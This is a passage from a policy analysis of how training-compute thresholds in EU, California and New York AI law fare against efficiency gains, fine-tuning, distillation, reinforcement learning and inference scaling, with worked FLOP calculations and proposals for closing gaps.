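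*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, comparing 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates each model's training compute from its parameters and tokens, and relates that compute to the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam, controlling for developer and release date. Between the first and last parts of the period, improvements shared across the field raised scores as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have. That is roughly 3.5-fold a year, measured between the midpoints of those parts.

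The compute needed for a fixed and fairly modest score fell more steeply. Among major developers, the least compute used to reach 15% (after a correction for guessing) dropped 50-fold in little more than two years, from about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to 2.5 × 10^21. Secret or company-specific methods contributed as much to this drop as shared ones. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the gain from shared methods was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, perhaps because some developers had concentrated on mathematics. The compute needed for a dangerous skill could likewise fall faster or slower than the average.

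Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models trained with the same amount of compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and the open-weight gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model does much better on MMLU, and Ho calculates from the difference that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model from September 2025, is a clearer case because it lies close to a legal threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, according to the discussion below Scher's post. That is a tenth of what Meta had used 14 months earlier for Llama 3.1 405B. On the index Scher used, which averages ten benchmarks, the DeepSeek model scored about 66, while Llama 3.1 405B scored between 25 and 30. Part of the difference comes from training the newer model to reason at length before it answers, which means each answer takes more compute. Even so, the AI Act's presumption applies to Llama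 3.1 405B but not to the more capable DeepSeek model.

Training compute is an imprecise measure of capability, even among one company's models. After allowing for release date and training compute, Mertens and colleagues found that a developer's most efficient models (at the 90th percentile) were 41 times as compute-efficient as its least efficient ones (at the 10th). Some of that spread reflects specialised models that do well on one benchmark and badly elsewhere. But a regulator that sees only a model's FLOP count cannot tell how efficient the model is or whether it is specialised.

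### The largest developers benefit too

Large developers may stay ahead of small ones even as training becomes more efficient. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance, so the developers that spend most move ahead again. Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to be the first to discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones, and others to reproduce them later.

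Pilz and colleagues measure investment in dollars, so their access effect combines cheaper chips with better algorithms. Cheaper chips let more companies afford a training run above a FLOP threshold, while better algorithms let them get the same capability from a run below it.

Suppose a new capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the largest run of its day. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after 2.1 years another developer can reproduce the capability with 10^25 FLOP, which is the lower threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would by then take about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and the best models would be further above both thresholds than before.

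The findings of Mertens and colleagues are consistent with this. Training compute accounted for 77% of the top model's performance at the start of the period they studied and 88% at the end. Efficiency mattered far more for small models that matched an earlier score. Leading developers also keep some of their methods secret, which slows everyone else. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) concludes that smaller developers would still catch up in the long run, as long as some progress continues to spread across the field.

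However, a model trained with less compute can be more capable than one trained with more. Epoch AI reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 scored 0.56 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the scale that Ho and colleagues built, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. Pilz and colleagues' argument gives stronger support to the claim that companies with the most compute will usually lead than to the claim that their best model will be the one with the highest FLOP count.

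### When a fixed threshold fails

A fixed threshold covers a capability until efficiency gains bring the compute it needs below the line. If the capability first takes K operations, the threshold is T and the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then:

years covered = log(K/T) / log(g)

A capability that first takes 10^27 FLOP stays above California's threshold for 2.1 years if g is 3, and above the European one for 4.2 years. If g is 20, the periods are nine and 18 months. A capability that first appears at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP stays above California's threshold for only two months, even when g is 3. As frontier training runs grow, new capabilities tend to start further above the threshold, so the law covers them for longer, while older ones drop below it.

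How much this matters depends on the harm. Some harms require only a certain level of skill. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon remains dangerous after better models exist. Pilz and colleagues suggest that biotechnology may favour the attacker in this way, since even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. For such harms, a fixed threshold fails once K falls below T, unless society has built other defences by then. Tests on the first model above the threshold show that the skill exists, and governments have until K falls below T to prepare. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a more distant limit, at which one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model and regulating by compute would probably stop working altogether.

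Other harms depend on the attacker having a better model than the defender. A company that uses the best available model to find software flaws can repair them before an attacker with a weaker model finds them, so the greater danger comes from an attacker with the leading model. A fixed threshold can address this kind of harm for much longer because it only has to cover the leading models, which it does as long as developers keep training them with more compute than the threshold.

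Defenders benefit from better models only if they use them. A hospital that hasn't updated its software for two years is still exposed to attacks that were new two years ago. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer can now train a model capable of those attacks with a ninth of the compute needed then.

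## Fine-tuning and distilling an existing model

A developer can get a capable model without training one from scratch by reusing the compute that went into an existing model. The developer can train the original model further, train a new model on its outputs, or enlarge it and train the larger version. Whether the earlier compute counts toward the new model's legal total depends on who trained the original model and whether the new model contains any of its parameters.

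Fine-tuning continues a model's training from the parameter values it learned in pre-training, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. Because the datasets are small, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025).

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). In the simplest version, the student trains on text the teacher writes in answer to prompts. In a fuller version, the student also learns from the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. If the next word in a text is "river", for example, these probabilities might show that "stream" was nearly as likely and "table" much less likely, so the student learns more from each token than it would from the text alone. The student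 usually has entirely new parameters, and far fewer than the teacher.

Model expansion copies a trained model's parameters into part of a larger network and adds new parameters. The larger network learns faster than one that starts from random values.

### How much compute reuse saves

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model can cut training compute by up to about tenfold, and that expansion saves 20% to 76%. They warn that these figures come from experiments that nobody designed to measure such savings. Some of the results behind them are:

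| Method | Example | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Best distilled language models, against ordinary models of equal performance | 60% less compute |
| Distillation | Orca, which learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT | 10 times less compute than ChatGPT |
| Distillation | MiniMA, which learned from Llama 2 7B | 50 times less compute |
| Kickstarting | Agents that learn a task from trained agents | 9.6 times fewer training steps |
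| Reincarnation | Agents that build on earlier agents, to match them | 10 to 15 times less compute |
| Reincarnation | The same, to surpass them | 2 to 5 times less compute |

Kickstarting and reincarnation are reinforcement learning techniques tested on games and similar tasks, so they are weak evidence about language models. For distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos reason that a student a tenth the size of its teacher needs about a tenth of the compute. This is a tenfold saving only if the student performs as well as the teacher, which they assume. For a threshold, it is more useful to compare the student with an ordinary model of equal performance. In the first row, that comparison gives a 60% saving, or a factor of 2.5.

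The highest saving reported for expansion, 76%, may also not be representative, because it came from DeiT-B, an image-recognition model. The same method saved 39% and 60% on two language models, and the other methods that Pistillo and Villalobos cite mostly saved between 20% and 55%. All of these models were small by current standards. If savings of 20% to 60% held for models near the thresholds, they would equal roughly two to ten months of algorithmic progress, assuming efficiency triples each year.

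In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues trained students and teachers of up to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, its training tokens and its teacher's loss. If the teacher already exists, or will serve many students, distillation beats ordinary training up to an amount of compute that grows with the student's size. Given enough compute and data, ordinary training catches up. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, it usually does better to spend the whole budget on ordinary training of the student.

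Distillation therefore saves little or no compute when the count includes the teacher's training and the teacher has only one student. Most of the reduction in the student's counted compute comes from leaving out the teacher's training. Busbridge and colleagues also found that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student if the gap in ability is too wide, so a developer can't improve a small model indefinitely by training bigger teachers.

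DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1, a model it trained to reason at length, shows that a distilled model can score close to its teacher. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1, and correctly answered 62.1% of a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5% for R1. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same 32-billion-parameter model, the model solved only 47.0% of the mathematics problems.

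The student's ability depended on its base model as well as on the 800,000 examples. Alibaba had pre-trained that base model on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek used to pre-train the base model for R1. Distillation replaced only the compute-intensive later training that had taught R1 to reason.

Small student models can come closest to matching larger models on narrow skills. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on synthetic data, with only about 2% more compute. Earlier models had needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on the same test. But small models still seem to lack larger models' ability to reason across subjects. This limitation offers some reassurance to regulators concerned with general capability, but less to those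 concerned with a single dangerous skill.

### When a second firm continues the training

The EU and California both count further training by the original developer toward a model's training compute. When another firm does the further training, the European Commission treats that firm as the model's provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the firm used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. This test never applies to the original developer, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary.

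The Commission chose a ratio because training on the same additional data takes more compute for a larger model. It set the ratio at one-third because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, but it doesn't derive the figure from any measurement. It accepts that few modifications are that large at present. A firm that exceeds the ratio on an ordinary model has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the firm takes on the full systemic-risk duties for the modified version.

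Suppose one firm trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a second firm modifies it with another 2.9 × 10^24. The second firm does not become a provider, because it used less than a third of the original compute (3.0 × 10^24). The modified model has taken 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP in all, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. If the first firm had done all the training, it would have had to notify the Commission, but because two firms shared the work, neither has systemic-risk duties for the result.

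With 7% more compute, the second firm would have used 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP and become a provider. The Commission's rule on inherited parameters would then require it to add the compute from the original training, bringing the total to 1.21 × 10^25 FLOP and triggering the presumption of systemic risk. That 7% separates having no duties from having the strictest ones, yet it is far smaller than the 30% error the Commission allows in a compute estimate. The ratio is only an indicator, so the Commission could still argue that the smaller modification had changed the model significantly.

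The guidelines also have no rule for adding up successive modifications by different firms. If five firms in turn each added 30% to the compute of the model they received, the last version would have 3.7 times the original compute, but no firm would have exceeded the ratio.

A second firm that doesn't know the original compute, and can't estimate it, faces a much stricter test. If the original is not a systemic-risk model, the Commission replaces the usual threshold with a third of 10^23 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^22. The second firm in the example used almost 90 times that amount, so it would become a provider, though it would not have become one if it had known the original figure. It would then need the original figure to determine whether the total exceeded 10^25. The rule therefore gives firms a reason to ask for the figure before they start.

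In California, a total of 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP is about an eighth of the threshold, so neither firm has duties. If each firm used ten times as much compute, 9 × 10^25 FLOP for the first and 2.9 × 10^25 for the second, the model would be harder to classify. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the statute's count as cumulative. On that reading, the combined model is a frontier model, at 1.19 × 10^26 FLOP.

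It's less clear that the second firm is a frontier developer. SB 53 reserves that term for someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to reach the threshold, and the second firm used only 2.9 × 10^25. If only its own compute counts, no frontier developer is responsible for this frontier model. If the original run counts too, anyone who briefly fine-tunes an open-weight model above 10^26 becomes a frontier developer, which legislators are unlikely to have intended. New York's statute uses the same wording. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

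California's vetoed SB 1047 addressed the fine-tuning of models that were already above its threshold. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a firm that fine-tuned such a model would have become the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. With less compute, the result would have been a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose unreasonable risks. The drafting was imperfect, because read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would exclude nearly all fine-tuned copies.

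The clause also wouldn't have settled the scaled-up example, because the first firm's model was below 10^26 when the second firm received it. SB 53 replaced SB 1047's separate fine-tuning threshold with a single compute total and dropped the category of derivatives. The single total works better when one developer trains a model in stages, but it leaves unclear who is responsible when different firms carry out those stages.

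### When the teacher stays in-house

The RAISE Act that New York Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute, as Alston & Bird explain. Cooley reports that the March 2026 amendment removed this clause. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now mentions only fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. California's SB 53 never had a distillation clause.

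A developer might train a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, keep it in-house, and release a student trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Under SB 53, the unreleased teacher is still a frontier model. If the company is a large frontier developer, its safety framework must cover the teacher's internal use and the protection of its unreleased weights, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes.

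SB 53 does not treat the student as a frontier model, so the developer can release it without a transparency report or an assessment of catastrophic risk, even though the public can use the student and not the teacher. Harm done by the student alone, like harm done by any other model below the threshold, would fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which New York copied. A regulator might argue, however, that the teacher contributed to any harm the student causes.

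New York's original clause would probably have covered this student. It applied to students whose teachers had used more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute. At Heim and Koessler's low estimate of $70 million for a 10^26 run, the teacher cost about $140 million and the student about $21 million, so both would have met the cost tests.

In the EU, the student's own 3 × 10^25 FLOP is enough for the presumption of systemic risk, so the teacher makes no difference. The equivalent gap appears at a tenth of the compute, with a teacher trained on 2 × 10^25 FLOP and a student on 3 × 10^24. The teacher's compute probably doesn't count towards that student's total, because the annex on counting in the Commission's guidelines excludes compute used to train a parent model for distillation, even if the parent "coincides with the concerned model". Other parts of the guidelines suggest that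 the teacher and student might be one model. They list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, and they treat everything a provider develops from its large pre-training run as the same model, but the annex's exclusion is more specific.

The compute that the teacher uses to produce training material does count, and it can be large. Suppose the student has N active parameters, and the teacher has ten times as many and supplies its probabilities for every token the student trains on. The teacher then performs about 20N operations per token and the student 6N, which raises the student's total from 3 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold. If the teacher instead writes 5% of the training text and none of its output is discarded, the total is only 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The European count therefore covers distillation from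 a teacher's probabilities quite well but largely misses distillation from text the teacher writes.

The teacher's provider might also have duties for that model in the EU. These normally begin when a provider places a model on the market, but the Commission also includes models used for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. Producing the training data for a commercial student could fit that description, but the guidelines don't address this use and require a case-by-case assessment.

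The result changes again if the student contains some of the teacher's parameters. A developer can make a small model by cutting parts out of a large one and then using distillation to restore the lost performance. The Commission counts the compute behind inherited parameters, and SB 53 counts modifications to a preceding model. If a student were made this way from the 2 × 10^26 FLOP teacher, all of the teacher's compute could count toward the student's total and make it a frontier model in California, while an equally capable student trained from random values would not be one.

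### The 15% rule

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning towards a threshold only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one stage or several. They wrote the rule for Executive Order 14110, which didn't say whether fine-tuning counted. They wanted to catch large-scale retraining without burdening the many people who adapt models with little compute. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone.

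Their 15% figure is meant to be the smallest increase in compute that produces a detectable improvement. From Hoffmann and colleagues' data, they estimate that loss has a standard deviation of about 1%, so a 2% fall would show a real improvement with 95% confidence. They then assume that loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.15:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

On this assumption, a 2% fall requires 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%.

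The calculation leaves out the part of the loss that training cannot remove, which comes from the unpredictability of the text. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, a compute-optimal model trained with 10^25 FLOP has a loss of 1.912, of which 1.817 is irreducible. Lowering the total by 2%, or 0.038, would remove 40% of the remaining 0.095. A new compute-optimal model would need about 18 times the compute to achieve this. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so an existing model would need about 190 times as many tokens of similar text. Training on 14.4% more tokens would lower the loss by about 0.1%.

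The 15% figure is roughly right if the 2% refers only to the reducible part of the loss. But the 1% variation used to justify the 2% is variation in the total loss, so the rule sets the threshold far too low by its own standard of detection.

The threshold for added compute is much too high if judged by how much fine-tuning can improve particular skills. Pistillo and Villalobos show large gains in mathematics for Minerva, which Google fine-tuned with less than 10% of the original compute. Erben and colleagues give a more extreme example from Tülu 405B, a version of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. One stage of its training, which taught it to prefer better answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, an eighty-thousandth of the original compute, and raised the average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. A test based on added compute could not catch a change like that without also catching almost every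 other modification.

The 15% line may still work as an administrative cut-off, but it would weaken current law for developers that modify their own models. If a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 1.2 × 10^25, the model is above California's threshold today. Under the 15% rule, the fine-tuning would not count and the model would stay below the threshold.

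The rule would be more useful if applied to a second firm. In the European example, the added 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP is 32% of the original, so a 15% test would make the second firm responsible for a model above the threshold. But a firm could avoid responsibility by stopping at 14%. A simpler approach would make the second firm responsible whenever the combined total crosses the threshold and its own contribution exceeds a small minimum. Legislators would still have to choose that minimum, but they could set it low enough to exempt only adaptations that use little compute.

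### Covering the students of a covered teacher

For distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating every student whose teacher is above the threshold, whether or not the developer has released the teacher. This would close the gap in the Californian example. It would also cover a tiny phone model trained on a frontier model's answers to summarise messages. Six people built Orca, and a rule without a minimum size would give a team like that the same duties as a leading laboratory.

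New York's abandoned clause was better designed in this respect. At Heim and Koessler's prices, its $5 million minimum corresponds to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would exempt nearly all small students. But the clause did not cover a student whose teacher used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, or one that learned from another student. Any such rule also has to define how much a model must learn from a teacher before it counts as a student, since text collected from the web now includes a lot of model output.

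Pistillo and Villalobos instead propose lowering the threshold tenfold for any model that reuses another, regardless of the teacher's size. The threshold would be 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU, so the Californian student, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, would be covered. But the tenfold adjustment is based on the weak estimate above. A 60% saving in compute would justify lowering California's threshold only to 4 × 10^25, which would not cover this student. And because developers often train on other models' outputs, the lower threshold could become the usual one for much of the industry.

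A rule based on the teacher's compute is easiest to enforce when one company owns both the teacher and the student, because it has the records for both. Enforcement is also manageable when the teacher is an open-weight model whose developer has published the number of training tokens, since anyone can then estimate the compute used to train it.

The teacher's training compute is much harder to estimate when the teacher is another firm's closed model, because the student's developer usually knows neither the model's size nor how long it trained. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way, even with full records, to work out how much of the teacher's training compute a student's improvement represents.

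A rule that covers all students above a minimum size would avoid that second problem, because applying it only requires knowing whether the teacher is above the threshold. Public documents could often show this. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each frontier model a developer releases, and the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models. New York's regulator must publish a list of large frontier developers that file disclosure statements, but the list doesn't identify their models.

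None of these documents has to disclose a teacher model that its owner has never released. If the owner sells the teacher's outputs to another firm, only the owner knows whether the teacher is above the threshold, so a law covering students would have to require the owner to tell the buyer. If a firm copies a rival's model without permission, it has a strong reason to deny that the student had a teacher. The rival could search its usage records for the firm's queries, but those records would not show whether the firm trained a model on the answers.

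When a firm fine-tunes a closed model through the owner's interface, the owner supplies the hardware and keeps the weights, so it can count the compute used for both the original training and the fine-tuning. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the firm or the owner has modified the model. If the owner has, the one-third test doesn't apply and all the compute counts towards its total.

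## Reinforcement learning and compute spent on answering

A developer can also improve a model without using another one, either by training it with reinforcement learning or by spending more compute on each answer. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 rely on both, which makes the two easy to confuse. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, so it is training, and its compute counts toward the thresholds in EU and California law. The compute a finished model uses to answer is inference, which doesn't count toward any compute threshold.

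### What a reinforcement learning run consists of

To train a reasoning model, a developer gives it a problem, such as a mathematics question with a known answer, and has it write several attempts. A grader scores each attempt. For mathematics or code, the grader can be a short program that compares answers or runs tests. For an essay, it is usually a reward model, which is another model trained to predict what people prefer. The training program adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated model.

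Only the adjustment step resembles pre-training, and it can be a small part of the total. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues report that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for a good move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on that move. Counting only the adjustment step would miss more than 99% of the compute.

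Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 14.5 trillion tokens. During reinforcement learning, the model generates 2 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on half of them. A reward model of the same size processes all 2 trillion tokens.

| Step | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.7 × 10^24 | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| Adjusting the parameters | 6 × 10^23 | 9.3 × 10^24 |
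| Writing the attempts | 4 × 10^23 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Running the reward model | 4 × 10^23 | 1.01 × 10^25 |

This model exceeds the European threshold only if the reward model's compute counts toward it. The annex on counting compute in the European Commission's (2025) guidelines doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name, so a developer has to infer the answer from more general rules.

The attempts, including the discarded ones, almost certainly count toward training compute because they are private synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would exclude most synthetic data but include these attempts, because they depend on the model's current state and would be much less useful for training a different model.

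The Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models but does not mention the compute used to run them. Its general rule covers all compute that contributes to the trained model's capabilities, which should include running a reward model to score outputs. Erben and colleagues reach the same result for a grader that stays fixed during training, but they would count the training of both models if the two train each other.

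Some developers have a model grade its own answers. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model, even if that model "coincides with the concerned model", but the same annex requires developers to count any compute that directly updates the model's parameters. These rules conflict when the same parameters are trained both to answer and to grade. Counting the compute seems safer, since otherwise a developer could relabel part of its ordinary training as reward-model training.

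The European count mostly excludes failed runs, as it does other experiments that only inform the researchers. But if a developer saves good attempts from a failed run and later trains a model on them, the compute used to generate those attempts should count.

California's SB 53 and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act both include computing "for" reinforcement learning. That wording most naturally covers writing and grading the model's attempts, since the method can't work without them. Neither statute settles whether training the reward model also counts.

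### How much reinforcement learning adds

Developers publish little about how capability grows with reinforcement learning compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reproduces a chart that OpenAI released with o1 in 2024. The chart shows the model's accuracy on competition mathematics rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning and, separately, with the compute used to answer. DeepSeek has disclosed more than its rivals. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of the training compute for its reasoning model R1 went to post-training. For Llama 3.1 405B, they estimate that supervised fine-tuning used roughly 1% as much compute as pre-training.

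If the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used for pre-training was four fifths of R1's total compute, the total was about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That puts R1 well below the European threshold, even with its reinforcement learning included. Erben and colleagues describe the gain in reasoning as disproportionately large for the compute, but warn that R1 is a single example.

*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives the best available estimate of the saving. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. But when post-training is 1% of the total, tripling it adds only about 2% to the compute counted toward a legal threshold, while tripling pre-training roughly triples the count.

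Epoch AI estimates that improved post-training lets a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a $20 million model with $2 million of improved post-training performs as well as a $200 million model with $2 million of the older kind. If each dollar buys the same number of operations, total training compute falls about ninefold, which is close to the tenfold gap between California's threshold and the EU's. Epoch AI calls its tenfold estimate rough because it rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

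This helps explain how OpenAI could release GPT-5 as a better model than GPT-4.5 while probably using less compute to train it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training if OpenAI had kept its earlier pace of growth. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 instead, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning on a larger model needs more time and compute for testing, good training problems take time to write, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

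Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, which the European count generally leaves out.

As reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training compute, further gains from it add more to the total that counts toward a threshold. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, a stage that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months, and tripling the stage from there would double the total. Epoch AI therefore doubted that the pace could last much more than a year, and expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs. However, a developer that only wants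 to match an older model's performance can still do so with far less compute than before.

### Ways to spend more on an answer

Reinforcement learning also teaches a model to use longer reasoning well. The model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and each step can build on the earlier ones. If it writes 20,000 tokens of working before a 200-token answer, it uses about 100 times as many operations as it would for the answer alone. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling.

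Parallel scaling means producing many separate attempts and selecting one. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of producing at least one correct solution in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. Something still has to pick out the correct one, such as a program that tests each attempt, a second model that ranks them, or a majority vote that selects the most common answer. Majority voting would fail here if the model gave the same wrong answer more than 1% of the time.

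Developers also combine these methods in teams of agents. Software divides a task among several copies of a model, gives them tools and a record of earlier work, and has some copies check what others produce. Ansari argues that the capability then lies in the surrounding software as much as in the model.

Having models work together doesn't change their training compute count. Erben and colleagues would not add up the training compute of separate models that cooperate without changing one another's parameters. Four models trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP each would therefore stay below California's threshold, although a single model made by merging them might exceed it. They argue that a group of models can rarely do something that none of its members can do alone. This is convincing when software merely sends each question to the most suitable model, but less so when agents spend days on different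 parts of a large project.

### The exchange rate with training

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can save about two orders of magnitude of training compute by using two to three orders of magnitude more inference than is normal for a compute-optimal model. Gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and coding, where five to six orders of magnitude more inference can save three to four orders of magnitude of training compute. In one of the mathematics results behind these estimates, making ten times as many attempts improved performance as much as using five times the training compute. In a coding test, a thousandfold increase in inference was equivalent to more than a hundredfold increase in training compute.

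A compute-optimal model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, has about 91 billion parameters, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP. If a user has it write 1,000 attempts at a problem and select the best, the answer takes about 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP. At the upper end of the general exchange rate, the result should be about as good as a single answer from a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, but the compute counted toward the legal threshold is still 10^24 FLOP.

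Pistillo and Villalobos give a similar example, in which inference rises from 10^11 to 10^15 operations. They call this three orders of magnitude, but it is four. Their conclusion still holds, because the model needs to gain only one order of magnitude in training compute to reach the European threshold.

Ord suggests a simpler rule, in which each order of magnitude of inference is worth 0.7 orders of pre-training:

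effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

In the example above, three orders of magnitude of inference compute would be equivalent to 2.1 orders of magnitude of training compute, which agrees well with the earlier estimate. But the two estimates are not independent, because both rely partly on a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, and Villalobos is also one of the two people who estimated the earlier rates.

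Newer results suggest that models can benefit from more inference compute than they once could, but they don't show how much training compute a given amount of inference can replace. Ord points to a test in which OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the small reasoning model o1-mini without its performance levelling off. These are different models, so some of the improvement came from training. Epoch AI's tenfold saving can't be attributed to inference alone either, because reasoning models both undergo more reinforcement learning and write longer answers.

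Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a common pattern in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute. Going from 10 attempts to 100 then raises accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 1,000, but uses a tenth of the additional compute.

### Where the gains stop

Spending more compute on answering helps most when answers are easy to check. Suppose a model is right on 1% of its attempts, and the checker accepts every correct attempt but also 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the accepted answers will be wrong, and generating more attempts doesn't improve that share. A proof checker accepts almost no wrong answers, and a good set of software tests accepts few. The only reliable way to check a business plan or a laboratory procedure may be to try it.

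The amount of training compute that extra inference can replace probably differs between the dangers that legislators worry about. An attacker can run a computer exploit against a copy of the target software and see at once whether it works. A novice who asks for help making a biological weapon can't easily tell a sound procedure from a plausible one, and testing each version takes materials, time and skill. Extra inference should therefore help models below a threshold catch up with frontier models more in cyberattacks than in biology, although longer reasoning may help with both.

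The base model also limits what repeated sampling can achieve. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 1,000 attempts is still only about one in a thousand. If the model lacks a necessary fact, it may fail however many attempts it makes. Ord doubts that a GPT-4-level model could have made good use of 100,000 times its normal inference, but notes that developers are quickly finding ways past such limits. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues observe that early language models produced such weak attempts that developers gained more by improving the model than by sampling from it more. Better pre-training has since made extra inference more worthwhile.

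Larger training runs keep an advantage even when models use more compute to answer, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's comparison showed. A model below the threshold may match a larger model's quick answer by running much longer, but the larger model can also run longer.

### Wide release and rare use

Training happens once, but a developer that relies on extra inference needs the extra compute for every answer. A compute-optimal model trained with 10^26 FLOP would need about 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP for the 1,000-token answer in the earlier example. The smaller model with its 1,000 attempts needs 100 times as much. After about 550 million such answers, the extra inference compute would exceed the training compute the developer saved by training the smaller model.

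Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that use of language models has grown to billions of queries a day, so a popular service could pass that point within days if it treated every query this way. Its developer would then do better to train a larger model, which might cross the threshold. Developers avoid much of this computation by adjusting the amount of inference to the task, so that a model reasons at length about difficult mathematics and very little about a simple question.

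Someone who needs only a few answers, however, would spend far less on repeated attempts with the smaller model than on training the larger one. At Heim and Koessler's low estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, the smaller model's 1,000 attempts at one problem cost about 13 cents. Ten thousand problems cost about $1,300, compared with $70 million to train the larger model. Real prices would be higher, because chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training and providers add a margin, but not by nearly enough to close the gap.

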